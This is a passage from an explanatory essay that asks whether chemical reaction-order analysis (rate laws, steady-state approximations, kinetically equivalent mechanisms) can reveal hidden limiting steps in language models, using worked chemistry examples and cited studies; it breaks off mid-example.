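# What reaction-order analysis can and cannot reveal about the hidden limiting steps of a neural network

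## What are reaction rate, concentration and order, and what could stand for them in a neural network?

Reaction-order analysis is a technique from chemical kinetics, the study of how fast reactions go. A chemist changes the amount of one ingredient, measures how the reaction's speed changes, and uses the relation between the two to infer steps that no instrument has observed directly. This relation is usually expressed as an exponent, called the order. Similarly, an experimenter can vary the question given to a language model and record how often the answer is right, without observing the computation in between. Whether the chemist's inference also works for neural networks is an open question. Reaction-order analysis is not an established method in interpretability, the field that studies what networks compute internally, although several groups of researchers have made the same kind of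 inference under other names.

### Rates and rate laws

The concentration of a substance is its amount per unit of volume, usually in moles per litre (a mole is a fixed, very large number of molecules). Chemists write the concentration of substance A as [A]. The rate of a reaction is how fast a concentration changes. Chemguide's *Orders of Reaction and Rate Equations*, a teaching page, gives the example of a reactant whose concentration at first falls by 0.0040 moles per litre every second. This rate falls as the reactant runs out, so chemists often compare initial rates, which they measure before the mixture has had time to change.

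A rate law is the measured formula that gives the rate as a function of concentrations. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) standardises the vocabulary, and IUPAC's *rate law* entry admits only concentrations and constant parameters into the formula. For many reactions it is a simple product of powers:

rate = k [A]^α [B]^β

The rate constant k depends on temperature but not on the concentrations. The exponent α is the order in A, β is the order in B, and their sum is the overall order. According to IUPAC's *order of reaction* entry, an order can be positive or negative, and a whole number or a fraction. An order of zero means that adding more of the substance does not change the rate, and a negative order means that adding more slows the reaction.

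Three invented experiments are enough to find both orders in a reaction between A and B.

| Run | [A] (mol/L) | [B] (mol/L) | Initial rate (mol/L per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.016 |

Runs 1 and 2 differ only in [A]. Doubling [A] quadruples the rate, and since 2² = 4, the order in A is 2. Runs 2 and 3 differ only in [B], and doubling it doubles the rate, so the order in B is 1. The rate law is therefore rate = k[A]²[B]. We can find k from any run. In run 1, 0.002 = k × 0.10² × 0.10, so k = 2.

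When chemists have more than a few runs, they take logarithms of the power law, which gives ln(rate) = ln k + α ln[A] + β ln[B]. A plot of log rate against log concentration is then a straight line whose slope is the order. In *Reaction Order*, Verrett (2020) works through four measurements on sulfuryl chloride, a compound that breaks down when heated, and gets a slope of 1.

All of this depends on changing one ingredient at a time. The *Comment on “Multidimensional kinetic study on the organocatalyzed ring-opening polymerization”* examines a reaction that uses a monomer, a catalyst and an initiator. One series of experiments gave the order in catalyst, but only the sum of the orders in monomer and initiator. Another gave the order in initiator, but only the sum for monomer and catalyst. Both series were needed to find the orders of 0.39 in catalyst and 0.42 in initiator. Language-model experiments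 have the same problem, because questions that involve more reasoning are usually also longer.

Ingredients whose concentrations stay constant cause a different difficulty. If [B] doesn't change, its effect becomes part of the measured rate constant, so the chemist observes rate = k_obs[A]^α, where k_obs = k[B]^β. The breakdown of table sugar in acid has a third-order rate law, but it looks first order because the concentrations of acid and water barely change during the experiment.

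### Order as a local slope

Plenty of reactions do not follow a power law at all. Burés (2017), in *What is the Order of a Reaction?*, gives a definition that covers them. At any chosen concentration, take the power law that touches the true rate curve there, with the same height and the same slope. Matching the height gives r = k[A]^α. Matching the slope gives dr/d[A] = kα[A]^(α−1). Substituting the k from the height condition into the slope condition leaves

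order in A = (dr/d[A]) × ([A]/r) = d ln(rate) / d ln[A]

The order is the percentage change in rate for a one per cent change in concentration, at that point on the curve. Economists call such a ratio an elasticity. Burés uses that name for the order of a whole reaction, but biochemists usually reserve it for the response of a single step.

A reaction with one reactant, A, and one catalyst shows why the general definition is useful. Doubling A doubles the rate when A is scarce. When A is plentiful, nearly every catalyst molecule is occupied, so adding more A barely changes the rate. Burés derives the order at any concentration of A as K/(K + [A]), where K combines the rate constants of the individual steps. As [A] rises, the order falls from near 1 towards 0, reaching one half when [A] equals K. The expression does not include the amount of catalyst, so adding catalyst speeds up the reaction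 without changing the concentration of A at which it saturates.

IUPAC uses a stricter definition and says it is "not useful to speak of orders of reaction" when the apparent order changes with concentration or as the reaction progresses. For neural networks, only the looser definition is workable, because nobody has a reason to expect a language model's accuracy to follow a power law over a wide range. An order quoted under the looser definition means little without the range of inputs over which it was measured.

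Under either definition, orders come from experiment, and the balanced equation for a reaction does not reveal them. Nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide react one to one, yet at 100 °C the rate goes as the square of the nitrogen dioxide and ignores the carbon monoxide. Hydrogen and bromine also combine one to one, to make hydrogen bromide, and Verrett gives their rate law as

rate = k_a [H₂] [Br₂]^(3/2) / ([Br₂] + k_b [HBr])

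Verrett calls the order in bromine "indeterminate" because bromine appears in two places in the rate law. The local slope for bromine can still be calculated, and it rises from 1/2 when there is hardly any product to 3/2 when there is a lot. The slope for hydrogen bromide falls from 0 to −1, so the product slows its own formation. These orders can't be read from the balanced equation, H₂ + Br₂ → 2HBr.

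### Steps and intermediates

The equation is misleading because it shows only what goes in and what comes out. Most reactions proceed through a sequence of elementary steps, called the mechanism. Each step is a single molecular event. IUPAC cautiously defines a reaction as elementary if chemists have not detected an intermediate and do not need to postulate one. An intermediate is something that one step makes and a later step uses up. For example, when acetaldehyde breaks down in heat, the intermediates include methyl radicals, short-lived fragments that are neither starting material nor final products.

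Theory fixes the order in advance only for an elementary step. By the law of mass action, the speed of such a step is proportional to the product of the concentrations of the molecules that meet in it, so if two molecules of A must collide, the order in A is 2. A mechanism therefore implies a rate law, which the chemist can compare with the measured one. Inferring the mechanism from the rate law is harder, because a whole-number order does not prove that the reaction has a single step. *IPLOT‐VKA*, a paper on a method for determining orders, points out that a reaction with many steps can also have a simple rate law, and that a law which looks simple on a small dataset may turn out to be complicated on a larger one.

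### The parts of a language model that matter here

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most current language models are transformers, in which each token position has a long list of numbers that a stack of layers updates in turn. A component called attention lets each position use information from earlier positions. *Modelling Chemical Reaction Networks using Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) describes the simplest kind of network, in which each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, passed through a nonlinear function. Transformer layers are more complex but use the same basic operations.

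The multipliers in those sums are the weights. Training sets them, and they then stay fixed while the model answers questions. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute, and they differ for every input. Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*: a model can use its activations to learn a new rule from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

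The model generates text one token at a time, adding each token to its input before running again. It can therefore handle a question that chains two fact lookups, or hops, such as "What is the capital of the country where Mount Fuji stands?", in two ways. If it may write out its reasoning, it can write "Japan" and then work from that text. If it must answer immediately, its first token has to be part of the answer, and "Japan" can exist only as a pattern of activations in the layers, if it exists at all. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions, which limits how much step-by-step work the model can do before that first token. Immediate answers are closer to the chemist's problem because written reasoning shows at least some of the intermediates, though it may not be a full record of the mechanism.

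### The proposed correspondence

| In a reaction | In a language model | Role in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Number of hops, filler tokens or attempts; length of the task | The experimenter sets it |
| Rate | Probability of success, or its logarithm | The experimenter measures it |
| Intermediates | Activations | Out of sight when only inputs and outputs are on record |
| Rate constants | Properties of the weights | Constant for a given model |

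Filler tokens are content-free text, such as a row of dots, placed between the question and the answer. They give the model more positions at which to compute. Attempts are repeated tries at the same problem. An order is then the slope of log success against the log of one of these inputs. It should be negative for hops and task length, which add work. For filler tokens and attempts, which add resources, it should be positive, or zero if the model already has enough of that resource.

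The second row of the table leaves open which quantity stands for the rate, and the measured order depends on that choice. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Its success over n hops is 0.9^n, which is 81% at two hops and 43% at eight. If success is the rate, the order is the slope of log success against log n. This slope is n × ln 0.9, or −0.21 at two hops and −0.84 at eight, so the order changes with n. If the rate is instead the negative logarithm of success, the same data give a rate of 0.105 × n, whose order in n is exactly 1 everywhere. A chemist doesn't have this choice, because the rate of a reaction is a physical quantity.

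Probabilities also cannot exceed 1, so a model that already answers 99% of questions correctly will show an order near zero in every resource, whatever goes on inside it. On a multiple-choice test, guessing keeps the score from falling to zero. Some of the inputs are also hard to place on a logarithmic axis. Hops come in whole numbers, so the slope compares neighbouring points and is not a true derivative. The natural baseline for filler tokens is zero, which has no logarithm.

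### What has no counterpart

Chemical kinetics relies on three things that neural networks lack, and the first is conservation of matter. Atoms that leave the reactants must turn up in the intermediates or the products, and chemists use this to constrain what the hidden steps can be. In the simplest reaction networks that Floyd and colleagues study, the concentrations of all species add up to a fixed total. Activations follow no similar rule. A later layer can use a result without consuming it, several layers can use the same result, and a layer can produce activations that no later layer needs. The term "intermediate" therefore has a weaker meaning for a neural network than for a chemical reaction.

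Neural networks also lack a law of mass action, and this is probably the more serious loss. In chemistry, that law is why an order carries information about molecules. An order of 2 in A suggests that two molecules of A, or something made from them, come together at or before the step that limits the reaction. A network layer adds up weighted inputs and applies a nonlinear function, and its behaviour need not follow a power law. If a model's success fell with the square of the number of hops, we couldn't conclude that hops interact in pairs. Any link between an order and a mechanism has to come from a separate model of the computation, such as the independent hops in the illustration above, and that model needs its own evidence.

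The measured variable also differs. Chemists measure change per second, while an experimenter who scores a network's immediate answers measures how often they are right. The time each answer takes depends mostly on the hardware and the length of the text, so a "slow step" has no literal meaning here. The limiting step can still be defined more broadly as the step whose improvement would raise overall success the most. Biochemists quantify how much each step limits a chemical pathway with a control coefficient, which is different from a reaction order.

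### Where the idea stands in the literature

Most published work that combines kinetics and neural networks uses networks to model chemistry, rather than kinetics to study networks. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-informed machine learning for combustion*, review one large part of this work, in which researchers train networks to solve the equations of chemical kinetics, replace computationally demanding simulations of burning fuel, and recover reaction steps from data. Reyes-Velázquez and Güttel (2026), in *Integral chemical reaction neural networks*, explain that a design called the chemical reaction neural network computes the logarithm of each reaction's rate as a weighted sum of log concentrations plus a constant. The weights are the reaction orders and the constant is ln k, because the network's designers built the law of mass action into it. Language models don't have this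 law built in, so their weights can't be read as reaction orders.

Even with that advantage, inferring a mechanism from a rate law remains difficult. Reyes-Velázquez and Güttel note that chemists still do this largely by experience and intuition, and they show that the true set of reactions can be impossible to recover even when the trained network fits the data well.

Floyd and colleagues trained simulated networks of chemical reactions to do a task that language models can do. The reaction rates depended on a list of items and a query, and the networks had to indicate which item the query resembled. Their accuracy was close to 100%, even on kinds of items that had not appeared in training. A transformer would solve this task by using attention to compare the query with each item. The reaction networks could not make these pairwise comparisons and relied on a geometric property of the whole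 input instead. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to infer a mechanism from behaviour, because two systems can do the same task well and have little in common inside.

A search for work that applies kinetic reasoning to language models themselves found one paper. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) proposes a rate law for how circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour, form during training. The law multiplies the number of places where the circuit could form, the frequency of attempts, the supply of relevant training data, and a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of parts still missing, then subtracts a term for destruction. Concentration is the share of relevant passages in the training text. In Dong's experiments, the capability appeared in none of the 12 runs below a threshold concentration and in all 10 runs above it. Above the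 threshold, the supply factor grew as the 0.62 power of the distance from it, an exponent much like a fractional reaction order.

Dong also borrows the idea of a rate-determining step, which in this theory is the final joint alignment of the missing parts. In a small test network, circuits of three, four and five parts that each lacked three parts took medians of 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 training steps to form. The waiting time seemed to depend on what was missing and hardly at all on circuit size.

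This is kinetics in the literal sense, since training unfolds over countable steps. Because it concerns training, it does not settle whether order analysis works on a finished model, where the weights no longer change and the question is how the model produces an answer. Many of Dong's results come from disabling parts of the network and observing what is lost, rather than from outside measurements alone. The networks are small by current standards, with at most 1.4 billion weights. Dong also interprets circuit formation as an escape over a barrier, as in a chemical reaction, but this rests on a mathematical assumption that Dong marks as unproved.

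Dong's most instructive result here may be a failed measurement. In an early version of the task, the network had to add up K earlier tokens, and Dong expected the waiting time to climb steeply with K. It rose from 300 steps at K = 2 to 1,738 at K = 3, then fell to 1,175, 938 and 962 for K = 4, 5 and 6. From K = 3 upwards, the network had found an algebraic shortcut that needs only two pieces of information however large K is, so Dong withdrew those cases as measurements of the barrier. The odd shape of the curve had shown that something was wrong, but it did not identify the shortcut. Dong first explained the shape by a half-finished sum acting as an intermediate, but that explanation failed when tested. A new set of inputs exposed the shortcut, because they were chosen so that the shortcut and the true sum would give different answers.

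## How do chemists get from a rate law to steps they cannot observe?

To find a mechanism, chemists propose a sequence of elementary steps, derive the rate law it implies, and compare that with the measured rate law. If the two disagree, they try another sequence. *Kinetic Mechanisms*, a textbook chapter from Colby College, adds two conditions. The steps have to add up to the balanced equation for the whole reaction, and a complete mechanism should also explain why the rate law changes with pressure or starting concentrations. A mechanism that passes these tests may still be wrong, because different mechanisms can predict the same rate law.

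The law of mass action gives the rate of each elementary step as a constant times the concentrations of the molecules that take part. Some of these rate laws contain the concentration of an intermediate, which chemists usually can't measure, so they have to replace it with something they can.

### A collision that the data rule out

Nitrogen dioxide transfers an oxygen atom to carbon monoxide: NO₂ + CO → NO + CO₂. The simplest mechanism would be a single collision between the two molecules, which would give the rate k[NO₂][CO]. An exam question from the University of Sydney (2012) gives three initial rates at 215 °C. The last column below shows the rates expected from a single collision, with k chosen to match the first run.

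| Run | [NO₂] (mol/L) | [CO] (mol/L) | Initial rate (mol/L per second) | Prediction for a single collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.263 | 0.826 | 1.44 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.44 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.263 | 0.413 | 1.44 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 0.526 | 0.413 | 5.76 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.44 × 10⁻⁵ |

The data fit rate = k[NO₂]², with the same k of about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ litres per mole per second in all three runs. Halving the carbon monoxide did not change the rate, but would have halved it if the reaction happened in a single collision. In the third run, the rate predicted for a single collision is too low by a factor of four. A single collision therefore can't be the mechanism at this temperature.

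An order of 2 in NO₂ suggests that two NO₂ molecules meet at or before the limiting step, and an order of 0 in CO suggests that carbon monoxide joins in afterwards. The textbook section OpenStax's *12.6 Reaction Mechanisms* gives a mechanism of this kind:

NO₂ + NO₂ → NO₃ + NO (slow)

NO₃ + CO → NO₂ + CO₂ (fast)

Adding the two steps cancels the intermediate, NO₃, and one NO₂, leaving the balanced equation. If every NO₃ molecule reacts with carbon monoxide almost as soon as it forms, carbon dioxide forms at the rate of the first step, k₁[NO₂]². Adding more carbon monoxide doesn't speed up the reaction because the supply of NO₃ limits the rate.

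OpenStax reports a different rate law above 225 °C, k[NO₂][CO], which a single collision between NO₂ and CO would give. The single-step mechanism that fails at 215 °C may therefore be correct at higher temperatures.

### Removing the intermediate from the formula

That case was simple because the slow step came first and involved only starting material. When the slow step comes later, its rate law contains an intermediate. Nitric oxide and chlorine combine to make nitrosyl chloride, 2NO + Cl₂ → 2NOCl, and the measured rate is k[NO]²[Cl₂]. Taken literally, this means that three molecules collide at once. According to OpenStax, such a collision is less than a thousandth as likely as one between two particles, although a few reactions, perhaps including this one, do seem to need it. Tel Aviv University's *Relating Reaction Mechanisms* works through an alternative in which only two molecules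 ever meet:

NO + Cl₂ ⇌ NOCl₂ (rate constant k₁ forwards, k₋₁ backwards)

NOCl₂ + NO → 2NOCl (rate constant k₂)

The product forms in the second step, so the rate is k₂[NOCl₂][NO], and we need an expression for [NOCl₂]. One way to get it is to assume a fast pre-equilibrium, in which the first step runs forwards and backwards so quickly that the two directions balance:

k₁[NO][Cl₂] = k₋₁[NOCl₂]

[NOCl₂] = (k₁/k₋₁)[NO][Cl₂]

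rate = k₂[NOCl₂][NO] = (k₁k₂/k₋₁)[NO]²[Cl₂]

This is the measured rate law. One nitric oxide molecule helps form the intermediate and another reacts with it, so the order in nitric oxide is 2, even though the two molecules never collide with chlorine at the same time. The measured rate constant is a combination of three rate constants. The assumption holds when NOCl₂ falls apart much more often than it reacts, that is, when k₋₁ is much larger than k₂[NO], even if the intermediate isn't scarce.

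The steady-state approximation is less restrictive about the relative speeds of the steps. It assumes only that the concentration of the intermediate barely changes, so that formation balances removal by both routes:

d[NOCl₂]/dt = k₁[NO][Cl₂] − k₋₁[NOCl₂] − k₂[NOCl₂][NO] ≈ 0

k₁[NO][Cl₂] = (k₋₁ + k₂[NO])[NOCl₂]

[NOCl₂] = k₁[NO][Cl₂] / (k₋₁ + k₂[NO])

rate = k₂[NOCl₂][NO] = k₁k₂[NO]²[Cl₂] / (k₋₁ + k₂[NO])

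If k₂[NO] is negligible beside k₋₁, the rate law reduces to the pre-equilibrium result. If k₋₁ is negligible instead, the rate becomes k₁[NO][Cl₂], because nearly every NOCl₂ that forms reacts to give product. Under this mechanism, the order in nitric oxide should therefore fall from 2 to 1 at high enough nitric oxide concentrations. A chemist who worked only at low concentrations would not see the change.

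A steady state requires a scarce intermediate, so the steps removing it must be much faster than the step making it. The steady state also takes time to develop. Colby College plots a reaction A → B → C whose two steps have rate constants of 0.10 and 1.0 per minute. The steady-state approximation gives [B] = 0.10[A]. After half a minute, it puts B at 9.5% of the starting material, while the exact solution gives 3.8% because B is still building up. After ten minutes, the approximation gives 3.7% and the exact solution 4.1%. The two would agree more closely if the rate constants were further apart.

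The same example shows how a step can disappear from the rate law. At steady state, C forms at the rate 1.0 × [B], which equals 0.10 × [A] because the rate constant of the second step cancels. Even perfect measurements of the rate would then contain almost no information about the fast second step.

We can now return to nitrogen dioxide and ask whether the first step really is the slow one. If NO₃ can also react with NO and turn back into two NO₂ molecules, the steady-state law is

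rate = k₁k₂[NO₂]²[CO] / (k₋₁[NO] + k₂[CO])

When carbon monoxide removes nearly all the NO₃, the rate reduces to k₁[NO₂]², which matches the measured rate law. When NO removes nearly all of it, the first step is in pre-equilibrium and the rate is proportional to [NO₂]²[CO]/[NO]. The order in carbon monoxide would then be 1, which the Sydney data rule out. Chemists can therefore use the measured orders to identify the first step as the limiting one, as well as to identify the sequence of steps.

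Direct measurements raise a serious question about the standard example that its good fit to the rate law did not reveal. The mechanism requires NO₃ to react with carbon monoxide far more often than with NO. Tyndall, Orlando and colleagues measured the reaction with NO between 223 and 400 K in *Rate coefficient for the reaction NO + NO3 → 2NO2*. For the reaction with carbon monoxide, Restelli, Ottobrini and Hjorth (1986) could set only an upper limit on the rate constant in *Reaction of the NO3 Radical with CO*. The step that textbooks label "fast" was apparently too slow for them to measure. This doesn't refute the mechanism, because rate constants change with temperature and the limit may be much higher at 215 °C.

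### An order that changes with pressure

Many gases break up or rearrange at a rate proportional to their own concentration, which looks like a step involving one molecule. This puzzled chemists, because a molecule needs extra energy to break up and normally gets it from a collision, and a collision involves two. In 1921 Frederick Lindemann and J. A. Christiansen proposed, almost simultaneously, that gaining the energy and breaking up are separate steps:

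A + M ⇌ A* + M (k₁ forwards, k₋₁ backwards)

A* → products (k₂)

M is any molecule that A happens to hit, such as an inert gas. The intermediate A* is a molecule of A with enough energy to react, and another collision may remove that energy first. The steady state gives

k₁[A][M] = k₋₁[A*][M] + k₂[A*]

[A*] = k₁[A][M] / (k₋₁[M] + k₂)

rate = k₂[A*] = k₁k₂[A][M] / (k₋₁[M] + k₂)

The order in M is the local slope of log rate against log [M], which is k₂/(k₋₁[M] + k₂). This is also the fraction of A* molecules that react before a collision removes their energy. So if the mechanism is right, chemists can measure the order to find this fraction, which they cannot observe directly. The following figures assume, for illustration, that reaction and energy loss are equally likely at 10 kilopascals, about a tenth of atmospheric pressure.

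| Pressure of M (kPa) | Order in M, and share of A* that reacts | Rate, as a share of its high-pressure limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

At the lowest pressure, collisions are so rare that almost every energised molecule (A*) reacts before it can lose its energy, and the limiting step is the collision that produces A*. At the highest pressure, most A* molecules lose their energy in another collision before they can break up, and the break-up is the limiting step. In a pure gas, A is also the collision partner M, so the total order in A falls from 2 to 1 as the pressure rises.

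Chemists often check this mechanism by measuring the rate law at both ends of the pressure range, according to Colby College. This is a harder test than matching one order, because the mechanism has to predict how the order changes with pressure. The rate falls off at low pressure, as the mechanism predicts. The mechanism also predicts a straight line when the reciprocal of the first-order rate constant is plotted against the reciprocal of pressure, but for many reactions the plot is clearly curved.

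Much of the trouble is that A* molecules have different amounts of energy. Those with more energy break up sooner, so the average over all of them doesn't follow a formula that treats A* as one substance. Chemists have kept Lindemann's steps but replaced his simple formula. Tsang and Herron (1991), in *Chemical Kinetic Data Base for Propellant Combustion*, multiply it by a correction from a more detailed theory. Their worked example is the formation of nitric acid from OH and NO₂ in nitrogen gas, which follows the same steps in the opposite direction. At 1,100 K and atmospheric pressure, its rate constant is only 0.17% of the high-pressure limit, so the pressure effect can be very large even at atmospheric pressure.

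### Saturation in enzymes

Enzymes show a similar levelling-off for a different reason. In 1912 Maud Menten joined Leonor Michaelis's laboratory in Berlin to study invertase, an enzyme that splits table sugar. The biographical article *Maud L. Menten* credits Menten with most of the measurements, and Victor Henri with first proposing the reaction scheme. In that scheme, the enzyme E binds the substrate S (here, sugar) to form a complex, which either falls apart again or releases the product P:

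E + S ⇌ ES → E + P

The rate constants are k₁ for binding, k₋₁ for falling apart and k₂ for releasing the product. The enzyme comes out of the reaction unchanged, so free and bound enzyme always add up to the total, [E]₀ = [E] + [ES]. In a steady state,

k₁([E]₀ − [ES])[S] = (k₋₁ + k₂)[ES]

[ES] = [E]₀[S] / (K_M + [S]), where K_M = (k₋₁ + k₂)/k₁

rate = k₂[ES] = k₂[E]₀[S] / (K_M + [S])

The Michaelis constant, K_M, is the substrate concentration at which the rate is half its maximum. The review *Enzymes* notes that the derivation applies to initial rates, when there is too little product for the last step to run backwards.

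The order in substrate is K_M/(K_M + [S]), the same expression that Burés obtained for a simple catalyst. In this mechanism it equals the share of the enzyme that is free, so an order of zero would mean that all the enzyme is occupied. At a substrate concentration of nine times K_M, the order is 0.1 and 90% of the enzyme is occupied.

In the nitrogen dioxide reaction, the order in carbon monoxide was zero because carbon monoxide entered after the limiting step and the species it reacted with, NO₃, was scarce, not because anything was saturated. A flat response shows that adding more of an ingredient won't help, but explaining why requires knowing the rest of the mechanism.

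Michaelis and Menten assumed a pre-equilibrium. They took the constant initial rate as a sign that binding had reached equilibrium, as *A historical overview of the need for distinction* explains, and so identified K_M with k₋₁/k₁, a measure of how readily the complex falls apart. Briggs and Haldane later applied the steady-state approximation and obtained the more general expression above. The two expressions agree when k₂ is much smaller than k₋₁, according to *Temperature- and pressure-dependent stopped-flow kinetic studies of jack bean urease*.

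Both versions predict a curve of the same shape, so fitting it can't show which meaning of K_M is correct. The fit gives only K_M and the maximum rate, which, according to Colby College, are not enough to find k₁ and k₋₁ separately. To separate them, chemists usually need experiments that disturb the mixture suddenly, such as by rapid mixing or a jump in temperature, and follow it before it settles.

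### Half a molecule of bromine

Hydrogen and bromine form hydrogen bromide with the measured rate law that Verrett gives:

rate = k_a[H₂][Br₂]^(3/2) / ([Br₂] + k_b[HBr])

A direct collision of H₂ with Br₂ would give an order of 1 in each and no dependence on the product. The measured law differs in two ways. First, when there is hardly any hydrogen bromide, the order in bromine is one half, which can't be the number of Br₂ molecules in a collision, but a reaction involving bromine atoms would explain it. If Br₂ splits into two atoms, and pairs of atoms recombine, the balance is k₁[Br₂] = k₅[Br]². The concentration of atoms is then proportional to the square root of [Br₂], so any step that needs one bromine atom will have an order of one half in bromine. Second, hydrogen bromide slows its own formation, which suggests that it reacts with an intermediate and undoes some of the progress.

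Colby College gives a mechanism with both features:

Br₂ → 2Br (k₁)

Br + H₂ → HBr + H (k₂)

H + Br₂ → HBr + Br (k₃)

H + HBr → H₂ + Br (k₄)

2Br → Br₂ (k₅)

The atoms are radicals, meaning they have an unpaired electron and react readily. The second step uses up a bromine atom and the third makes a new one. This creates a chain reaction, in which a single atom can lead to many molecules of product before it recombines with another.

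There are two scarce intermediates, and each needs its own steady state. For hydrogen atoms,

k₂[Br][H₂] = k₃[H][Br₂] + k₄[H][HBr]

For bromine atoms, the steps that swap one kind of atom for the other cancel when we add the two balances. Only splitting and recombination are left:

[Br] = (k₁/k₅)^(1/2) [Br₂]^(1/2)

Hydrogen bromide forms in the second and third steps and disappears in the fourth. Using the hydrogen balance to simplify,

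rate = k₂[Br][H₂] + k₃[H][Br₂] − k₄[H][HBr] = 2k₃[H][Br₂]

Solving the hydrogen balance for [H] and substituting gives

rate = 2k₂(k₁/k₅)^(1/2) [H₂][Br₂]^(3/2) / ([Br₂] + (k₄/k₃)[HBr])

This has the measured form, with k_a = 2k₂(k₁/k₅)^(1/2) and k_b = k₄/k₃. The two measured constants combine five rate constants, so the experiment can't determine the five individually.

The mechanism also explains why the orders drift as the product, HBr, accumulates. A hydrogen atom can react with Br₂, which carries the chain forward, or with HBr, which reverses the previous step. If a fraction f of the hydrogen atoms react with HBr, the order in HBr is −f and the order in Br₂ is ½ + f. When a quarter of them do, the orders are −0.25 and 0.75. As with Lindemann's mechanism, the fractional order measures how a hidden intermediate divides between two reactions.

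If the chain started with hydrogen molecules splitting and ended with hydrogen atoms recombining, the same algebra would give an order of one half in hydrogen and one in bromine when no product is present. The measured orders are the other way round, so this version fails. Colby College's mechanism leaves out the reverse of the third step, so it can hold only while the reaction is far from equilibrium.

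Half orders also appear in other radical reactions. In *Oxidation of Carbon Monoxide by Methoxy-radicals*, heat splits dimethyl peroxide into methoxy radicals, which convert carbon monoxide to carbon dioxide. At low pressures of carbon monoxide, the reaction was first order in carbon monoxide and half order in peroxide. Above 120 torr, roughly a sixth of an atmosphere, it was zero order in carbon monoxide and first order in peroxide. A simple radical mechanism explains both results. When carbon monoxide is scarce, most of the radicals react with each other in pairs, so the rate depends on the square root of the peroxide concentration. When it is plentiful, nearly every radical reacts with carbon monoxide, and the break-up of the peroxide sets the rate. The two orders change together because they depend on the same intermediate.

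### Flooding all the ingredients but one

Chemists often measure such orders by the isolation method, in which they supply every ingredient except one in large excess. Suppose A and B react one to one with rate = k[A][B]^β, and the mixture starts with 0.001 moles per litre of A and 0.1 of B. Using up all the A lowers B by only 1%, so B stays nearly constant and A decays exponentially with the rate constant k_obs = k[B]^β. Repeating the experiment with 0.2 moles per litre of B multiplies k_obs by 2^β, so comparing the two values of k_obs gives β.

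The shape of the decay in a single run also gives the order in A. If the decay is exponential, its time constant doesn't depend on the initial amount of A, so the chemist needs only a signal proportional to [A]. This is very useful for short-lived substances, whose absolute concentration is hard to determine. Lade, Livesey and colleagues (2025) used such conditions in *Kinetics of the Reaction Between the Criegee Intermediate CH2OO and NO2* to study a highly reactive molecule, which they made with a laser flash and followed by the light it absorbed.

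Tyndall and colleagues studied the reaction between NO and NO₃ by supplying excess NO and following NO₃ by its fluorescence in some runs, and supplying excess NO₃ and following NO in others. The two methods rely on different absolute concentrations, so an error in either concentration should make the results disagree.

Flooding can also change which step limits the reaction. Colby College discusses a family of reactions in which a compound RX loses a fragment X⁻ reversibly, and the remainder, R⁺, then combines with another reactant, N. The steady-state law is

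rate = k₁k₂[RX][N] / (k₋₁[X⁻] + k₂[N])

When N is in large excess, almost every R⁺ goes on to product and the order in N is 0. If X⁻ is in large excess instead, most R⁺ turns back into RX and the order in N is 1. Each order is correct under its own conditions. Chemists test a proposed mechanism by adding X⁻ and checking whether the order changes as the mechanism requires.

Parallel routes are a harder problem for this method. In another of Colby College's examples, tert-butyl alcohol reacts in acid with chloride and bromide, both in excess. The observed rate constants are 0.112 per minute for the chloride product and 0.332 per minute for the bromide product. Someone who measured only the alcohol would see an exponential decay with a rate constant of 0.444 per minute, as if there were only one route. Measuring the two products separately reveals both routes, and the ratio of chloride to bromide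 product stays at about one to three throughout the reaction.

### What makes the inference possible

All of these inferences depend mainly on mass action, because it stops chemists from adjusting the form of a step's rate law to fit the data. Once they propose that NO₂ collides with CO, the rate must be k[NO₂][CO], with only k left to choose. If they could give that collision any rate law, they could assign it k[NO₂]² and keep the single-step mechanism, and no measurement of orders could rule out any mechanism.

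The list of plausible steps is also short. Each step has to conserve atoms and rarely involves more than two molecules, and the intermediates have to be fragments that could form from the ingredients. For small molecules, chemists can list nearly all the possibilities. Tsang and Herron arranged 28 species involved in the burning of the propellant RDX in a grid with a cell for each pair, then collected or estimated rate constants for the reactions that mattered. Even so, they did not claim to have found the correct mechanism.

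Tsang and Herron describe the elementary step as the first transferable piece of kinetic information. A rate constant measured in one apparatus applies to the same step in a flame or in the atmosphere, if the temperature and, where it matters, the pressure are the same. Chemists can therefore test a mechanism in parts, as they did with the measurements on NO₃. Transferable rate constants also make large mechanisms workable. One model of ozone in the lower atmosphere, cited by Colby College, has 70 species and about 140 steps, far more than any overall rate law could reveal. A model of that size needs independent measurements to be trustworthy. Tsang and Herron warn that with so many parameters "one can always 'fit' a particular experimental observation", and that only correct inputs will make the model work elsewhere. They judge even the best rate constants to be uncertain by 10 to 20%.

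In a language model, an assumption such as independent hops could replace mass action, because it yields a prediction that data can contradict. The short list of plausible steps is harder to replace, because training can produce computations that nobody thought to propose, such as the shortcut in Dong's network.

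## When do different mechanisms give the same rate law?

Mass action and a short list of plausible steps let chemists reject many mechanisms, but often more than one still fits the data. Mechanisms that predict the same rate law are called kinetically equivalent, and measuring that rate law more accurately doesn't help chemists choose between them.

### Three routes from nitric oxide to nitrogen dioxide

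Nitric oxide reacts with oxygen to form nitrogen dioxide, 2NO + O₂ → 2NO₂, and the measured rate is k[NO]²[O₂]. The most literal explanation is that two NO molecules and one O₂ molecule collide at the same time. Mass action then gives the measured rate law.

Alternatively, two NO molecules could pair up before they meet any oxygen:

NO + NO ⇌ N₂O₂ (k₁ forwards, k₋₁ backwards)

N₂O₂ + O₂ → 2NO₂ (k₂, slow)

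If the first step is in equilibrium, [N₂O₂] = (k₁/k₋₁)[NO]², so

rate = k₂[N₂O₂][O₂] = (k₁k₂/k₋₁)[NO]²[O₂]

Or one NO molecule could bind to oxygen first and meet the other NO afterwards:

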